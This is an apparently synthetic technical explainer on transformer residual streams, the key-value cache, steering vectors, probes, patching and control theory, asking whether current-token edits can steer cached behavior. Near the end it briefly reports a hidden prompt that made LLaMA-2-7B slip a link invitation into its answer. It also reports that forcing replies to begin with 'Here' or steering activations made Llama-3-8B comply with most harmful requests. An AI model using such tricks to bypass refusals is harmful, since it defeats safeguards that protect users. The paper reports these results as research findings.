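# When residual stream interventions cannot steer behavior carried in a transformer's key-value cache

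## The residual stream, the key-value cache and the ways to intervene on them

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most such models are decoder-only transformers, neural networks that take the tokens so far and return a probability for every candidate next token. A transformer uses two kinds of internal data. The residual stream is the vector held for each token at each layer, to which the network's blocks add their outputs. The key-value cache, or KV cache, stores vectors called keys and values for tokens the model has already processed, which the model reads when it processes later tokens. Researchers can change a model's behavior without retraining it by altering either kind of data while the model runs. The usual method alters the residual stream at the token being processed, which leaves the cache entries of earlier tokens unchanged.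 A behavior that depends on those entries may therefore persist, or disappear for a few tokens and then return.

### From tokens to logits

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which gives a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers in a small model and sometimes more than ten thousand in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) preferred the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding" because it stresses the vector's residual nature, and because they believed that parts of the vector often serve tokens other than the current one.

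Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual vector of the token at position $i$ on entry to some layer. A head multiplies it by three fixed weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head then compares the query of position $i$ with the keys of all positions up to and including $i$. With $d$ for the length of a key, the weight that $i$ gives to position $j$ is

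$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

and the head's output, which the block adds to the residual stream at $i$, is

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives these formulas in slightly different notation. Queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and values determine what it contributes. Current models also normalize $x_i$ before the multiplication and rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Neither step matters for what follows, since each uses only one position's vector and its place in the sequence.

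Information passes from one token to another only through attention. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that the MLP operates only on the current position. The MLP multiplies the vector at that position by one matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the original vector.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final residual vector into one score, called a logit, per vocabulary entry, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The logits at the last position determine the next token. That position is also the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, so it is a natural place to look for and edit any computation that depends on the whole prompt.

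### Why the model can keep old keys and values

The sums above stop at position $i$. In practice, the model computes scores for all pairs of positions and adds a mask to them. *DropKV* (2026), a paper on trimming the cache, defines this mask as 0 where $i \ge j$ and $-\infty$ otherwise. The softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of zero, so no token can read a later one.

It follows that later text cannot affect earlier vectors at any layer. The third token's vector on entry to layer 1 is its embedding, and its vector on entry to layer 2 depends only on the layer 1 vectors of tokens one to three. The same holds at each later layer, so adding more tokens does not change the keys and values of the first three. The model can therefore compute them once and keep them.

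This property comes from causal attention and does not hold for all language models. Nguyen-Tri, Ranjan and Shen (2025), in *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs*, contrast it with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over repeated passes and let every position attend to every other. In these models, a token's keys and values change as other tokens change, so a cached copy becomes outdated.

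### Prefill and two decoding steps

A toy model with three layers and one head per layer receives the prompt "The sky is", which we can treat as three tokens.

During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. At layer 1 it computes a query, a key and a value for each of the three tokens, stores the keys and values, and uses the queries to compute the attention outputs. The MLP then runs, and the updated vectors pass to layer 2, which has its own weight matrices and its own part of the cache. After layer 3 the model computes the logits at "is" and picks "blue", so it produces the first word of the answer during prefill, before decoding begins.

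In the first decoding step, the model embeds "blue" and sends that one vector up through the layers. At each layer it computes a single query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with four keys: three from the prompt and its own. The logits give "today" as the next token. In the second step, the model does the same for "today", now with five keys at each layer, and produces a full stop.

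| Stage | Tokens processed | Keys and values stored at each of layers 1, 2 and 3 | Discarded afterwards | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | The, sky, is | The, sky, is | queries, attention weights, head and MLP outputs, residual vectors, logits | blue |
| Decoding step 1 | blue | blue | the same, for "blue" | today |
| Decoding step 2 | today | today | the same, for "today" | . |

At the end, the cache holds fifteen key-value pairs, one for each of the five tokens at each of the three layers. The full stop has no pairs yet because the model has emitted it but not processed it. A standard implementation keeps none of the residual vectors that produced these pairs.

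The key-value cache is large in real models. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how serving systems manage the cache, gives its size in bytes as $2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$, for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads of dimension $D$, $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. The 2 counts keys and values separately. A model of the Llama-3.1-70B type, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and dimension 128, needs about 320 KiB per token at two bytes per number, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. Because recomputing these entries takes a lot of computation, some systems let requests that begin with the same text share one copy. A token may then read keys and values from a run that ended before the intervention began.

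### Three kinds of edit

A current-token edit changes the residual stream of the token being processed, after the model has written the earlier cache entries. In the toy example, we might add a vector to "today" as it enters layer 2. The edit changes the query of "today" at that layer, which can shift attention from one stored entry to another. It also changes what "today" contributes from that layer on. The entries already stored for the prompt stay the same. Because attention weights are never negative and sum to one, the head still takes a weighted average of those stored values and the new value from "today", whatever the query is.

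A past-position edit changes the residual stream of an earlier token while the model processes that token, for example by adding a vector to "sky" during prefill. This changes the cache entries for "sky" at later layers, as well as those of the later tokens that attend to it. If the cache already exists, the experimenter has to rerun the model from "sky" onward.

Whether an edit counts as a current-token edit or a past-position edit depends on which output token is being considered. If the edit is made at "is", the last token of the prompt, it is a current-token edit with respect to "blue". It is a past-position edit with respect to the tokens after "blue", because the model reads the altered cache entries for "is" when it generates them. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use this in a method that edits a short span starting at the final prompt token, sometimes that token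 alone, and then lets the model continue without further edits. Papers do not always make the distinction clear. "Steering at the last token" can mean a single edit in prefill or a new edit at every decoding step. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, distinguishes both from an edit at every prompt position. According to Huang, whether the effect persists depends on whether the edited module can influence a key or value that later steps will read.

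A cache edit changes the stored keys or values directly. In the version by Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, the model first completes prefill, and then at each layer the experimenter adds a fixed vector to the key and another to the value of one chosen token:

$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v$$

Here $S^k$ and $S^v$ are the added vectors, and $c^k$ and $c^v$ set their strength. The model does not process the chosen token again, so changing the layer 2 entry of "sky" in this way does not change its layer 3 entry, which would need a separate edit. A past-position edit at layer 2 would have carried through to layer 3.

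### Steering vectors, probes and patching

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream to push behavior in a chosen direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes the common recipe, which starts from two sets of prompts, such as safe and malicious requests about code. One records the residual vectors at some layer, averages them within each set, and takes the difference of the averages as $v$. Steering then replaces $h$ by $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. It has no effect if $\alpha$ is too small and ruins the text if $\alpha$ is too large. In the paper's simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as $\alpha$ grows and then falls, and tests on eleven language models support this. A steering vector can therefore fail because of its strength or direction alone, and an experiment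 has to rule this out before attributing the failure to the cache. Many methods add the vector at successive prediction positions, making a new current-token edit at each step. Each steered token then leaves altered entries in the cache, while the entries of the unsteered prompt stay as prefill computed them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of an internal vector $h$ from a weighted sum, $w \cdot h + b$. For example, one can fit $w$ and $b$ on vectors recorded from true and false statements, then test them on new ones. If the probe succeeds, a weighted sum can extract the property from the vector. This does not show whether the model uses the property, which is the question Huang uses to separate readout from intervention. If moving the vector along $w$ changes the answer, that is better evidence of use, particularly when compared with a control that moves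 it equally far in a random direction. A probe at the current token may also detect something that attention fetched from an earlier token's cache entries a layer or two below, so its success does not show where the model stores the information.

Activation patching tests the causal effect of an internal value by replacing it with the corresponding value from another run. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and records the value, runs it on a second prompt for comparison, and then runs the second prompt again with the recorded value in place. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures the effect with the logit of the correct token minus the logit of an alternative, and counts a flip when the alternative has the higher logit. The paper distinguishes patching from three related operations: setting a neuron to zero, setting it to its average over other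 prompts, and setting it to its value on some different prompt. The replaced value can be a single neuron, a head's output, a whole residual vector or a pair of cached keys and values, so the word "patching" alone does not specify which of the three kinds of edit took place.

Causal tracing is activation patching swept over layers and token positions to locate where information matters to an output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the two names for one method, but the sweep produces the familiar map, with a cell for every combination of layer and position. Most cells lie at earlier tokens. A patch there is a past-position edit, and it measures the joint effect of the replaced vector and all the keys and values the model then computes from it. A related tool, attention knockout, stops one token from attending to a particular earlier token but leaves the earlier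 token's key-value entry intact.

### Which stored entries an edit can change

The formulas for keys, values and attention determine how far an edit to the residual stream spreads. Suppose the edit changes the input of layer $L$ at position $p$.

The keys and values of $p$ at layer $L$ are products of that input with fixed matrices, so they change, and so do those at every layer above. Those below layer $L$ stay the same because the model computed them before the edit. A later token's vector is unchanged at the input of layer $L$, but attention in that layer reads the altered keys and values of $p$. This changes the later token's residual stream, and therefore its own keys and values from layer $L+1$ upward. Tokens before $p$ cannot attend to $p$, so their keys and values stay the same. An edit to "sky" at the input of layer 2 has the following effect on the stored keys and values.

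| | The | sky (edited) | is | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | same | changed | changed | changed |
| Layer 2 | same | changed | same | same |
| Layer 1 | same | same | same | same |

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, checked the rule on saved tensors. They altered one MLP neuron at one position in layer 29 of Qwen3-4B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 35. The MLP comes after the attention block in each layer, so this is equivalent to editing the input to layer 30. The keys and values at that position changed only in layers 30 to 35. Nothing changed at lower layers or at earlier positions.

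The layer of an edit therefore limits how much of its effect the cache can carry forward. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, intervene at layer 43 of a 48-layer model, at the last position before the answer, which leaves only a few layers whose cache entries can record the change. An edit above the last attention block reaches no keys or values, but it can still affect later positions by changing which token the model emits. A different token has a different embedding, which changes every cache entry at its position, from layer 1 up. The grid assumes that the text stays the same, and an experiment on what the cache carries must also keep the text fixed.

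"Changed" in the grid may refer to a large change or a negligible one. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a cache that another version of the model had written. At layer 37, swapping in the other version's cache for that layer alone changed the attention output by a median of 0.019, on a normalized measure of squared error. Swapping in a residual vector that earlier layers had computed from the other version's entries changed it by 0.473, and making both swaps changed it by 0.530. Most of the disturbance at that layer therefore came from earlier layers, through the current token's residual vector, so restoring the right cache entries at a late layer may fail to restore the answer.

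### Two senses of "the residual stream"

The literature uses "the residual stream" in two senses, and the claim that interventions on it cannot steer cached behavior is plausible only if the term means the stream of a single token. Elhage and colleagues use it this way, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* likewise describes parallel streams, one per position. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead consider the residual vectors at all positions up to the present, and argue that the cache adds no information to them. If the term covers the vectors of all tokens at all layers, the claim is false, because editing a vector at a past position is then an intervention on the residual stream, and it changes the cache.

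The claim concerns a model that has already filled its cache, where a behavior depends on some of the entries. The experimenter may edit only the current token's residual stream, at any layer and by any amount. The questions are whether such an edit can produce the behavior that different cache entries would have produced, and whether the effect lasts after the edit. An edit at a high layer could override what attention has just retrieved from the cache and so produce the behavior, but the effect would not last if the next token retrieved the same information again.

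## What an edit can reach: observability and controllability

Control theory treats reading a system's internal quantities and changing them as separate problems. The distinction matters for the cache because an experimenter may be able to read a cached fact from the current token's residual stream but be unable to change that fact by editing the stream.

### States, inputs and outputs

A system has a state, an input and an output. The state is whatever one needs to know about the present to predict what later inputs will do. The input is what the controller may choose at each step, and the output is what someone can measure. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat prompting as a control problem and describe a system by two maps. A transition map takes the present state and input to the next state, and a readout map takes them to the output. In the simplest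 case both maps are linear and stay the same over time:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t$$

The state $x_t$ is a list of $n$ numbers, $u_t$ is the input and $y_t$ is the output. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it, and the system is controllable if every state is reachable from every starting state. Over $n$ steps the system moves from $x_0$ to

$$x_n = A^n x_0 + A^{n-1}B u_0 + \dots + AB u_{n-2} + B u_{n-1}$$

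The first term would occur without any input. The others are combinations of the columns of the controllability matrix

$$R = [\,B \;\; AB \;\; \dots \;\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns span. The system is controllable exactly when $R$ has rank $n$, and allowing more than $n$ steps adds no new directions.

A system is observable if its outputs and inputs together determine its starting state. With no input, the outputs are $Cx_0$, $CAx_0$, $CA^2x_0$ and so on. They determine $x_0$ exactly when the observability matrix $O$, which stacks $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ vertically, has rank $n$. Mabrok and Zafari (2025) give both tests in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* as background to a study of Mamba, a type of language model that uses a recurrence in place of attention.

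Output controllability requires only that the inputs can bring the output to any chosen value. For $p$ outputs, this holds exactly when $CR$ has rank $p$. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024) dates this condition to 1960. Bhargava and colleagues point out that reaching a given state is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching a given output. It is not necessary because many states can give the same output, so the controller may have to reach only one of them. Even full control of the state is not sufficient if a row of $C$ is all zeros, because the corresponding output then stays at zero.

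Making an output reach a value once is also easier than making it follow a whole sequence of values over time. *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) calls the first point-wise output controllability and the second functional output controllability. In text generation, this is roughly the difference between forcing the next token and controlling the whole answer.

### A memory that can be read but not changed

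The smallest system with the relevant structure has two numbers, a memory $m$ and a current value $r$. The memory stays fixed. At each step the system reads the memory with strength $a$, and the experimenter adds an input $u$. With a prime for the value after the step,

$$m' = m, \qquad r' = a\,m + u$$

and the output is $r$. The memory plays the part of an old cache entry, and $r$ plays the part of the current token's residual stream. In matrix form, with the state written as $(m, r)$,

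$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ a & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ a & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The controllability matrix $R$ has rank 1. Its top row is all zeros, so no sequence of inputs affects $m$. The observability matrix $O$ has rank 2 whenever $a$ is not zero, so an observer who knows $u$ can compute the memory as $m = (r' - u)/a$. The product $CR = (1 \;\; 0)$ has rank 1, which equals the number of outputs, so the experimenter can give $r$ any value.

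Take $m = 3$ and $a = 2$, and suppose the experimenter wants an output of −2.

| Step | Input $u$ | Memory $m$ | Output $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −8 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | −8 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The input fully controls the output in steps 2 and 3, but the old behavior returns as soon as the input stops. A linear probe trained on $r$ in unedited runs would recover $m$ perfectly. Moving $r$ along the probe's direction would change the output at that step but leave the stored value at 3. Such a change in output is the usual evidence that a model uses a direction.

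### Adding a write path

A transformer differs from this system in one important way: the current token also leaves keys and values behind. To represent this, let the system store the value of $r$ from the edited step in a new slot $n$. Later steps read the average of what the two slots contribute:

$$r' = \tfrac{1}{2}(a\,m + n) + u$$

Without an edit, $n$ is 6 and the output remains 6. If the experimenter forces the output to −2 for one step and then stops, the slot stores −2 and every later output is $(6 - 2)/2 = 2$. The memory $m$ is still 3, and the full state $(m, n, r)$ is still not controllable, but part of the edit's effect lasts because later steps read the slot.

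A single edit can also produce a lasting −2, but it has to overshoot first. The slot must hold −10, since $(6 - 10)/2 = -2$, and storing −10 requires making the output −10 during the edited step. The immediate and lasting effects depend on the same number, so the experimenter cannot choose them separately.

If every step writes a slot and all slots count equally, the input needed to hold the output at −2 shrinks with each step. The first three inputs are −8, −4 and about −2.7, because each steered step stores another −2. After three steps the slots contribute 6, −2, −2 and −2, which average 0. If the steering then stops, each later step outputs and stores 0, so the average stays at 0.

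Equal weights make this example favorable to steering. A real attention head may give nearly all its weight to the original entry because that entry's key matches the query. With 95% of the weight on the original and 5% on a slot holding −2, the later output is 5.6, almost the old value. Whether a brief edit has a lasting effect therefore depends on how strongly later tokens attend to the entries it leaves, compared with earlier entries.

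### The cache as the state of decoding

Write $S_t$ for all the keys and values stored when the model starts to process token $s_t$. The input $u_t$ is whatever the experimenter adds to that token's residual stream at one or more layers. One decoding step is then

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{(k_t^{\ell}, v_t^{\ell}) : \ell = 1, \dots, N\}, \qquad y_t = h(S_t, s_t, u_t)$$

for a model with $N$ layers. The output $y_t$ is the vector of logits, from which the model picks $s_{t+1}$. Strictly, the state is the cache together with the token the model is about to process. The entries in $S_t$ pass to the next step unchanged, as $m$ does, and the new keys and values correspond to the slot $n$.

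In an unedited model, the tokens determine the cache, so they are a sufficient state on their own. After an edit, two runs with the same text can have different keys and values, and they can continue differently. An analysis of interventions therefore has to treat the cache, or the tokens plus a full record of the edits, as the state.

The three kinds of edit change different parts of this state. In the table, "earlier" and "later" are relative to the edited position, and the text stays the same.

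| Edit | Earlier positions | Edited position | Later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-token edit at the input of layer $L$ | none | layer $L$ and above | layer $L+1$ and above, for tokens generated afterwards |
| Past-position edit at the input of layer $L$, with a rerun from there | none | layer $L$ and above | layer $L+1$ and above, including tokens already in the text |
| Cache edit at layer $L$, without a rerun | none | only the entries the experimenter overwrites | layer $L+1$ and above, for tokens processed afterwards |

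The rank tests do not apply directly to a transformer, because it is nonlinear and its state grows. But no test is needed to show that a current-token edit cannot change the old cache entries, whatever its size or layer. The equation that carries those entries forward does not include the edit.

A residual stream edit can change the cache entries at the edited position, but it may not be able to set them to arbitrary values. A layer computes its keys and values from the same residual vector. If that vector has $d$ numbers and the layer stores $d$ numbers for keys and $d$ for values, the edit has only $d$ numbers to set $2d$. Editing the cache directly can set all $2d$ separately. This limit need not apply to models in which many query heads share a few key-value heads, because they store much less per token.

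### Changing what the current token reads

The reading strength $a$ was constant in the two-number system, but in a transformer it corresponds to attention weights, which an edit at the current token can shift by changing the query.

Suppose a head attends to two stored values, +1 and −1, with weight $w$ on the first and $1 - w$ on the second. Its output is $w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1$. Editing the query can move this output anywhere between −1 and +1 without changing the cache, so a behavior that depends on one entry may disappear because attention has shifted to another. Some steering vectors appear to work partly by redirecting attention in this way. But no query can make these two entries produce an output of 5. The experimenter would have to add the difference after the head, or through the current token's own value.

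Queries also affect what an observer can infer. While an entry receives no attention, $a = 0$ and the entry does not affect the output. A later question may lead the model to attend to it, revealing a difference between two caches that had produced identical text until then.

### One edit for two questions

So far the experimenter has had a single target. Now suppose a document in the cache makes the model answer yes to question A and no to question B. We represent these answers as cached values of +1 and −1, which are both 0 in a run without the document. The experimenter wants to reproduce the document's effect by adding a vector to the current token's residual stream.

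Question A needs $u = +1$ and question B needs $u = -1$, so no constant $u$ gives both answers. The constant with the smallest average squared error is 0, which means making no edit. An edit that depends on the question can give both answers. If $q$ is +1 for question A and −1 for question B, then $u = q$ works. In a full model, the experimenter could compute how each attention block's output would change if the document were in the cache, and add that change at every layer. This reproduces the document's effect exactly, but the experimenter has to do the lookup outside the model.

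A constant edit to the query has a similar limitation. Suppose the document is present and the experimenter wants to swap the answers to questions A and B. A head reads the first entry if its key scores higher than the second's. The score difference, $q \cdot (k_1 - k_2)$, is positive for question A and negative for question B. Adding a constant vector $c$ to the query changes both differences by the same amount, $c \cdot (k_1 - k_2)$. This can make the head read the same entry for both questions, but it cannot make the head read the second entry for A and the first for B.

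These arguments assume that the constant has the same effect for both questions, but the layers above an edit are nonlinear, so its effect may differ. If they multiplied the added number by $q$, the constant $u = 1$ would yield +1 for question A and −1 for question B. The example therefore doesn't rule out a single steering vector that serves two questions, but it shows that such a vector depends on later computation that already distinguishes them. Experiments that stored a pet's name and a dislike of jazz as steering vectors provide some evidence for the limit in real models.

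Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) build this requirement into their definitions in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. They call a feature of the robot's behavior controllable at a layer if a single map from old to new activations brings the feature into a target range for every input in a given collection. Whether a feature is controllable therefore depends on which maps are allowed. Their controller uses a linear readout of the current activations. It adds nothing if the readout is already in range, and otherwise adds the smallest vector that moves the readout to the edge of the range. This is more flexible than adding a constant vector, but much less flexible than applying an arbitrary function of the question.

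### What "cannot steer" can mean

A claim that current-token edits cannot steer a cached behavior is incomplete unless it specifies which edits are permitted. It may mean that no fixed vector works for all the questions that read the cache, as in the document example, or that no edit below a certain size works. In the two-number system, an input between −5 and +5 can bring the output from 6 down to 1 but cannot make it negative. Size limits matter in practice because strong steering ruins the text. The claim may also mean that an edit works only while it is applied.

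Without such restrictions, the claim is usually false. The logit of token $k$ is the product $w_k \cdot h$ of that token's row in the unembedding matrix with the normalized final residual vector $h$. To make $k$ the most likely token, the experimenter can replace the final vector with one recorded on any prompt where the model predicts $k$. The cache cannot affect the logits after this replacement, because no attention block remains. This fails for tokens that no vector can make the most likely, such as a token whose row is an average of other tokens' rows. The experimenter can make the model produce almost any text by repeating the replacement at every step.

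Forcing the model's output tokens controls the output but not the old cache entries. The experimenter must also know the desired text in advance, so forcing gives little evidence about whether the model can be made to behave differently on new questions. But the forced tokens enter the cache, so they may still influence later text after the forcing ends.

### What researchers have proved about language models

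Existing proofs about language models define the state in several ways, and most do not treat the cache as a separate state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, take the state to be the last $c$ tokens, where $c$ is the context length. They prove that if the model is deterministic, an observer can reconstruct the whole state from the output after $c$ steps, because by then the state consists entirely of tokens that the model has emitted. They also prove that if the model feeds back a continuous vector instead of a token, some choice of model and feedback matrix makes the state impossible to recover. This does not mean that the state is unrecoverable in every trained model with such feedback.

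The guarantee also fails when the provider puts a hidden system prompt before the user's text. Liu and colleagues tried 100 hidden prompts of one token each and had the models choose the most likely token at every step. After up to 100 output tokens, the largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text still contained about 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. A user prompt optimized to expose the differences reduced the largest group to about 1% in a GPT-2 test with 1,000 hidden tokens. They also constructed a continuous hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B first give the same answer as it did with a harmless prompt, then later insert an invitation to visit a link. A hidden prompt affects later tokens through its cache entries, so identical text does not establish that two caches are equivalent. Logits would reveal more than text, because choosing one token discards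 most of the information in them.

On the side of control, Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on what a bounded input can do to attention. They consider a single self-attention layer without a causal mask. It receives $m$ imposed tokens, which the controller cannot change, and $k$ control tokens, whose vectors have length at most $M_u$. The desired output is an exact vector for each imposed token. For imposed token $i$, let $Y_\perp$ be the part of its output, computed without any control tokens, that is perpendicular to the desired vector. No control input can reach the target if

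$$\|Y_\perp\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u$$

Here $g_i$ is the total unnormalized attention weight on the imposed tokens, $e^{\alpha}$ is an upper bound on the unnormalized weight of one control token, and $\sigma_v$ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector.

For example, let $g_i = 100$, $e^{\alpha} = 5$, $k = 4$ and $\sigma_v M_u = 3$. The control tokens can receive at most $20/120 = 1/6$ of the attention, so they contribute a vector of length at most $3/6 = 0.5$. At least five sixths of the imposed tokens' contribution remains. If $\|Y_\perp\| > 0.6$, the remaining perpendicular part is longer than 0.5, so the control tokens cannot cancel it.

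The proof depends on a property of the softmax that also applies to the cache. For a fixed query, new entries take weight away from the old ones but leave the ratios among the old weights unchanged, so they shrink the old entries' contribution without changing its direction. Learned prefixes, which add trained keys and values to the cache, have the same limit within a layer. The theorem does not cover a complete transformer, where residual connections, MLPs and further layers give the controller more options. Even if the controller cannot produce an exact vector, it may still be able to produce the desired token.

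In experiments on full models, Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. Across 5,000 passages, they succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the actual next token, in all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). The rate was over 85% for targets among the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely, and 46% in Falcon-7b for targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking. These rates are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that exists. However, a prompt allows more control than a current-token edit. Because it comes before the passage, the model recomputes every cache entry for the passage, which a current-token edit cannot make it do. The experiments also measured control over only one token, not a longer answer.

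Steering can take a model to states that prompts cannot reach. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that when an experimenter adds a steering vector at every position, no ordinary prompt produces the same activations, with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof assumes real-analytic activation functions (a class of smooth functions) and a finite amount of training. It covers steering vectors computed as a difference of averages. The result is only mildly surprising, since there are finitely many prompts of bounded length and the activations occupy a continuous space. It rules out only exact matches and does not establish how close a prompt could come.

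One of their theorems is directly relevant to the cache. If a steering vector makes the activation at one position equal to the activation from another prompt, the two runs almost surely differ again at the next position. The next token also depends on the earlier tokens, whose activations still differ, so matching one residual vector does not match the full state. The theorem does not give the size of the difference, which could be too small to affect the text.

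Mishra and colleagues also provide evidence that a prompt can produce the same kind of output as steering without reaching the same internal state. They made models begin their replies to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the share of requests the model complied with from 4% to 93%, judged by matching phrases in the replies, while steering raised it to 99%. A version of the model trained to resist internal perturbations complied with 91% of the requests under steering but none after "Here". A behavior may therefore be reachable even when a particular internal state is not, and two methods that sometimes have the same effect may not always work equally well.

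In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) instead treat the layers as time steps. Their state is the last token's residual vector, with the vectors of all other tokens held fixed. For small edits around an ordinary run, they approximate each layer by a matrix and reduce the state to 32 dimensions. They used this to predict how much an edit at each layer would change a concept score, such as toxicity, at the end of the model. In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured rankings of layers had a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 on every task shown. The average correlation was 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2 model, and they tested no other model family.

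Their approximation also gives the cheapest way to spread an edit over several layers. If $h$ lists the effect of a unit edit at each layer and $\Delta y$ is the desired change in the score, the edit with the least energy, meaning the smallest sum of squares, is

$$u^{\star} = \frac{\Delta y}{\|h\|^2}\, h$$

If the effects at three layers are 1, 2 and 2 and the desired change is 9, the edits are 1, 2 and 2, with a total energy of 9. Editing the last layer alone requires an edit of 4.5, with an energy of 20.25. In GPT-2-large, Nettasinghe and Joseph found that editing only the last layer reached the target score but often took about ten times the energy of their schedule.

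This model describes one token's pass through the layers. The cache entries of earlier tokens affect the model's matrices but are constants within it. The model omits the keys and values that the edited token adds to the cache, so it can predict the immediate effect of an edit but not whether the next token will return to the old behavior.

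## Rebuilding and replacing the cache

Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, so the cache contains nothing that the residual stream did not contain first. Qasim and colleagues concluded from this in March 2026 that the cache is redundant, which is an objection to treating it as a separate state. If they are right, it may seem strange that an edit to the residual stream could fail to change a behavior that depends on the cache.

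### Exact reconstruction

A token's position and the residual vector entering a layer determine the token's key and value at that layer. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, including SmolLM2-135M, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3-4B. They recorded the cached keys and values and the residual vectors entering every layer, then recomputed the keys and values from those vectors. In the five models that use full attention throughout, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones exactly at every layer.

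Gemma 3-4B was the exception. In 29 of its 34 layers, a token attends only to a limited window of recent tokens. The recomputed values in these layers were exact, but the keys were not, because the vector alone does not give the position number the model had used to rotate the key. When Qasim and colleagues ran Gemma with a simple recomputation in place of the cache, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice sentence-completion test, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorKV*, fixed the mismatch by storing the position number with the vector, which takes four bytes per token. So Gemma's cache holds no hidden information about the text either.

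Qasim and colleagues also asked each of the six models why the sky is blue. Each model answered twice, generating 30 tokens each time, once with the cache and once by processing the whole text from scratch at every step. The models always chose the most likely token. Each model's two outputs were identical, but generation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

Their last test patched between two prompts, one about the capital of Australia and the other about the language people speak in France. At a chosen layer of SmolLM2-135M, they replaced the France prompt's residual stream with the Australia prompt's and let the model continue. It output "Canberra". They then measured the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of an ordinary run on the Australia prompt. The divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, was zero at all 30 layers, and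 at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

This patch must have covered every position. Both prompts end in a question mark, so replacing only the last token's vector at the first layer would have swapped in an identical embedding and changed nothing. Once the vectors at all positions come from the Australia prompt, the rest of the computation is the same as in the Australia run, so the divergence has to be zero. The test confirms that no information bypasses the residual stream, but it is not evidence of what an edit at a single position can do.

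### The vector that KV-Direct stores

Qasim and colleagues used the result to build KV-Direct, a system that saves memory by keeping one residual vector per token and recomputing keys and values as needed. For Gemma 3-4B, the vector takes 5 KB per token, compared with 136 KB for the cache. However, the reconstruction test used a different vector for each layer, while KV-Direct keeps one for all layers, so it matters which one it keeps.

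Li and colleagues, including Qasim, describe KV-Direct as one end of a range of methods that store residual vectors at selected layers. KV-Direct stores only the input to the first layer, which is the token's embedding, so it would lose nothing by storing the token's ID instead. To recover the keys and values of layer 20, it has to run the first 19 layers again on all the stored tokens. Rebuilding the whole cache is therefore almost the same as repeating prefill.

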